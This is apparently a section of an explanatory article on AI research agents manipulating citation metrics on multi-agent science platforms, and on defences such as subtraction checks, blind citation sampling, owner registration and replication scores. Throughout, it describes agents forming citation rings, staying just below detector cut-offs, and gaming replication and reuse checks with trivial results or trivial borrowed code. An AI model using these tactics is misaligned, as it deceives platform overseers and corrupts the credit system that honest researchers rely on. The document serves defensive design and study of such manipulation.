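Bibliometricians can subtract the citations that come from one source and see whose citation metrics fall. Kojaku and colleagues did this for two anthropology reviews that cited a group of journals 233 times. Without those citations, the impact factors of four of the journals would have been more than 26% lower.

An operator can do the same calculation for every agent. In the network of 16, each agent receives 100 citations without manipulation, and removing one donor lowers another agent's total by an average of 6.7%. If A adds one citation to B in each of its 20 papers, B receives 120 citations, 26.7 of them from A. Removing A then lowers B's total by 22%. The manipulation is harder to detect if five donors split the 20 extra citations, because each adds only four. An operator could remove donors in groups of five, but B has 3,003 such groups, and some would look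 suspicious by chance.

An operator can also rerun the whole network without A. This shows how much B depended on A more realistically than subtraction does, because the other agents would write different papers and might find B's work on their own. But two runs would differ even if both included A, so the operator would need several runs with A and several without, and a full ASCollab run allows up to 25,600 research steps before any reviewing. Subtraction makes more sense as a routine check, with full reruns for serious suspicions.

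### Calculating the measure outside the agents' control

Agents rewarded for citations can learn to stay just below a detector's cut-off. A platform can reduce this by changing how agents earn credit. Nobody appears to have tested the defences below on agents competing for citations.

The simplest method is to deny agents access to the citation calculation. Agents in ASCollab cannot edit their own citation totals, but they still choose the references that the system counts.

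A platform could limit agents' choice of what to cite by showing them random sets of papers with the authors hidden and rewarding each paper for how often agents cite it when they see it. Partners could then not seek out each other's work. This resembles random reviewer assignment, which limited collusion in simulations by Li and colleagues, but only when there were many reviewers. In a network with 320 papers, a random set of 30 would include almost two by any given partner on average, and the agent might recognise them by their style. Agents could also raise their scores by writing about topics that the shared model tends to cite.

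Limiting the influence of extreme values would help somewhat. Li and colleagues found that dropping the highest and lowest review score for each paper removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers. A platform could similarly ignore citations from each recipient's largest donor. Honest agents would lose some credit, and a ring could get around the rule by recruiting another donor.

### Registering owners

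*Traxia* proposes two levels of registration for AI agents. If an agent uses an open model, the platform compares the declared model with public records. If the model is proprietary, a person must sign a statement about the agent's history, and that person loses reputation if the statement proves false. Each entry in the history includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

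These codes protect the record from later changes, but an operator could still invent a history at the start and find a colleague to sign it, which *Traxia* acknowledges as an open problem. The penalty would deter the colleague only if the platform was likely to discover the lie. Registration also does not stop two honestly registered owners from having their agents cite each other.

Parts of the identity system exist in the prototype, but the system for staking reputation on papers is still only a proposal.

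### Rewarding replication and reuse

A platform could reward papers whose results other agents can reproduce. *Traxia* would calculate a score like this:

*replication score = weight of successful replications ÷ weight of all replications*

*Traxia*'s formula weights each replication by how closely it follows the original study. A paper that nobody has tried to replicate starts at 0.5. One reported success from a partner would raise the score to 1, and three failures of equal weight would then lower it to 0.25. *Traxia* calls for independent replications, but the formula gives a partner's report the same weight as anyone else's. Agents could also publish trivial results that are certain to replicate. A platform could reduce both problems by choosing replicators at random and giving more credit for surprising results, though it would then have to judge which results are surprising.

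Replication would be more reliable if the platform could run it itself instead of relying on agents' reports. In *Agentic Publication Protocol*, Lu and Qi (2026) propose a format that packages a paper with its code, data, software requirements and instructions for an AI agent. They cite a study of papers in *Science* in which researchers could obtain the code and data for only 44% of the papers and reproduce the main findings of 26%. The format would make computational research easier to replicate, but it wouldn't let the platform repeat a laboratory experiment.

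The same packages would let a platform reward reuse, for instance when a later paper's program runs code from an earlier one. Using code takes more work than adding a reference, but an agent could still run a partner's code and ignore the output. To catch this, the platform could rerun the later analysis without the borrowed code and give credit only if the result changed. An agent could pass this test by borrowing something trivial, such as the function that loads the data, because the analysis would fail without it even though any agent could write a replacement in seconds.
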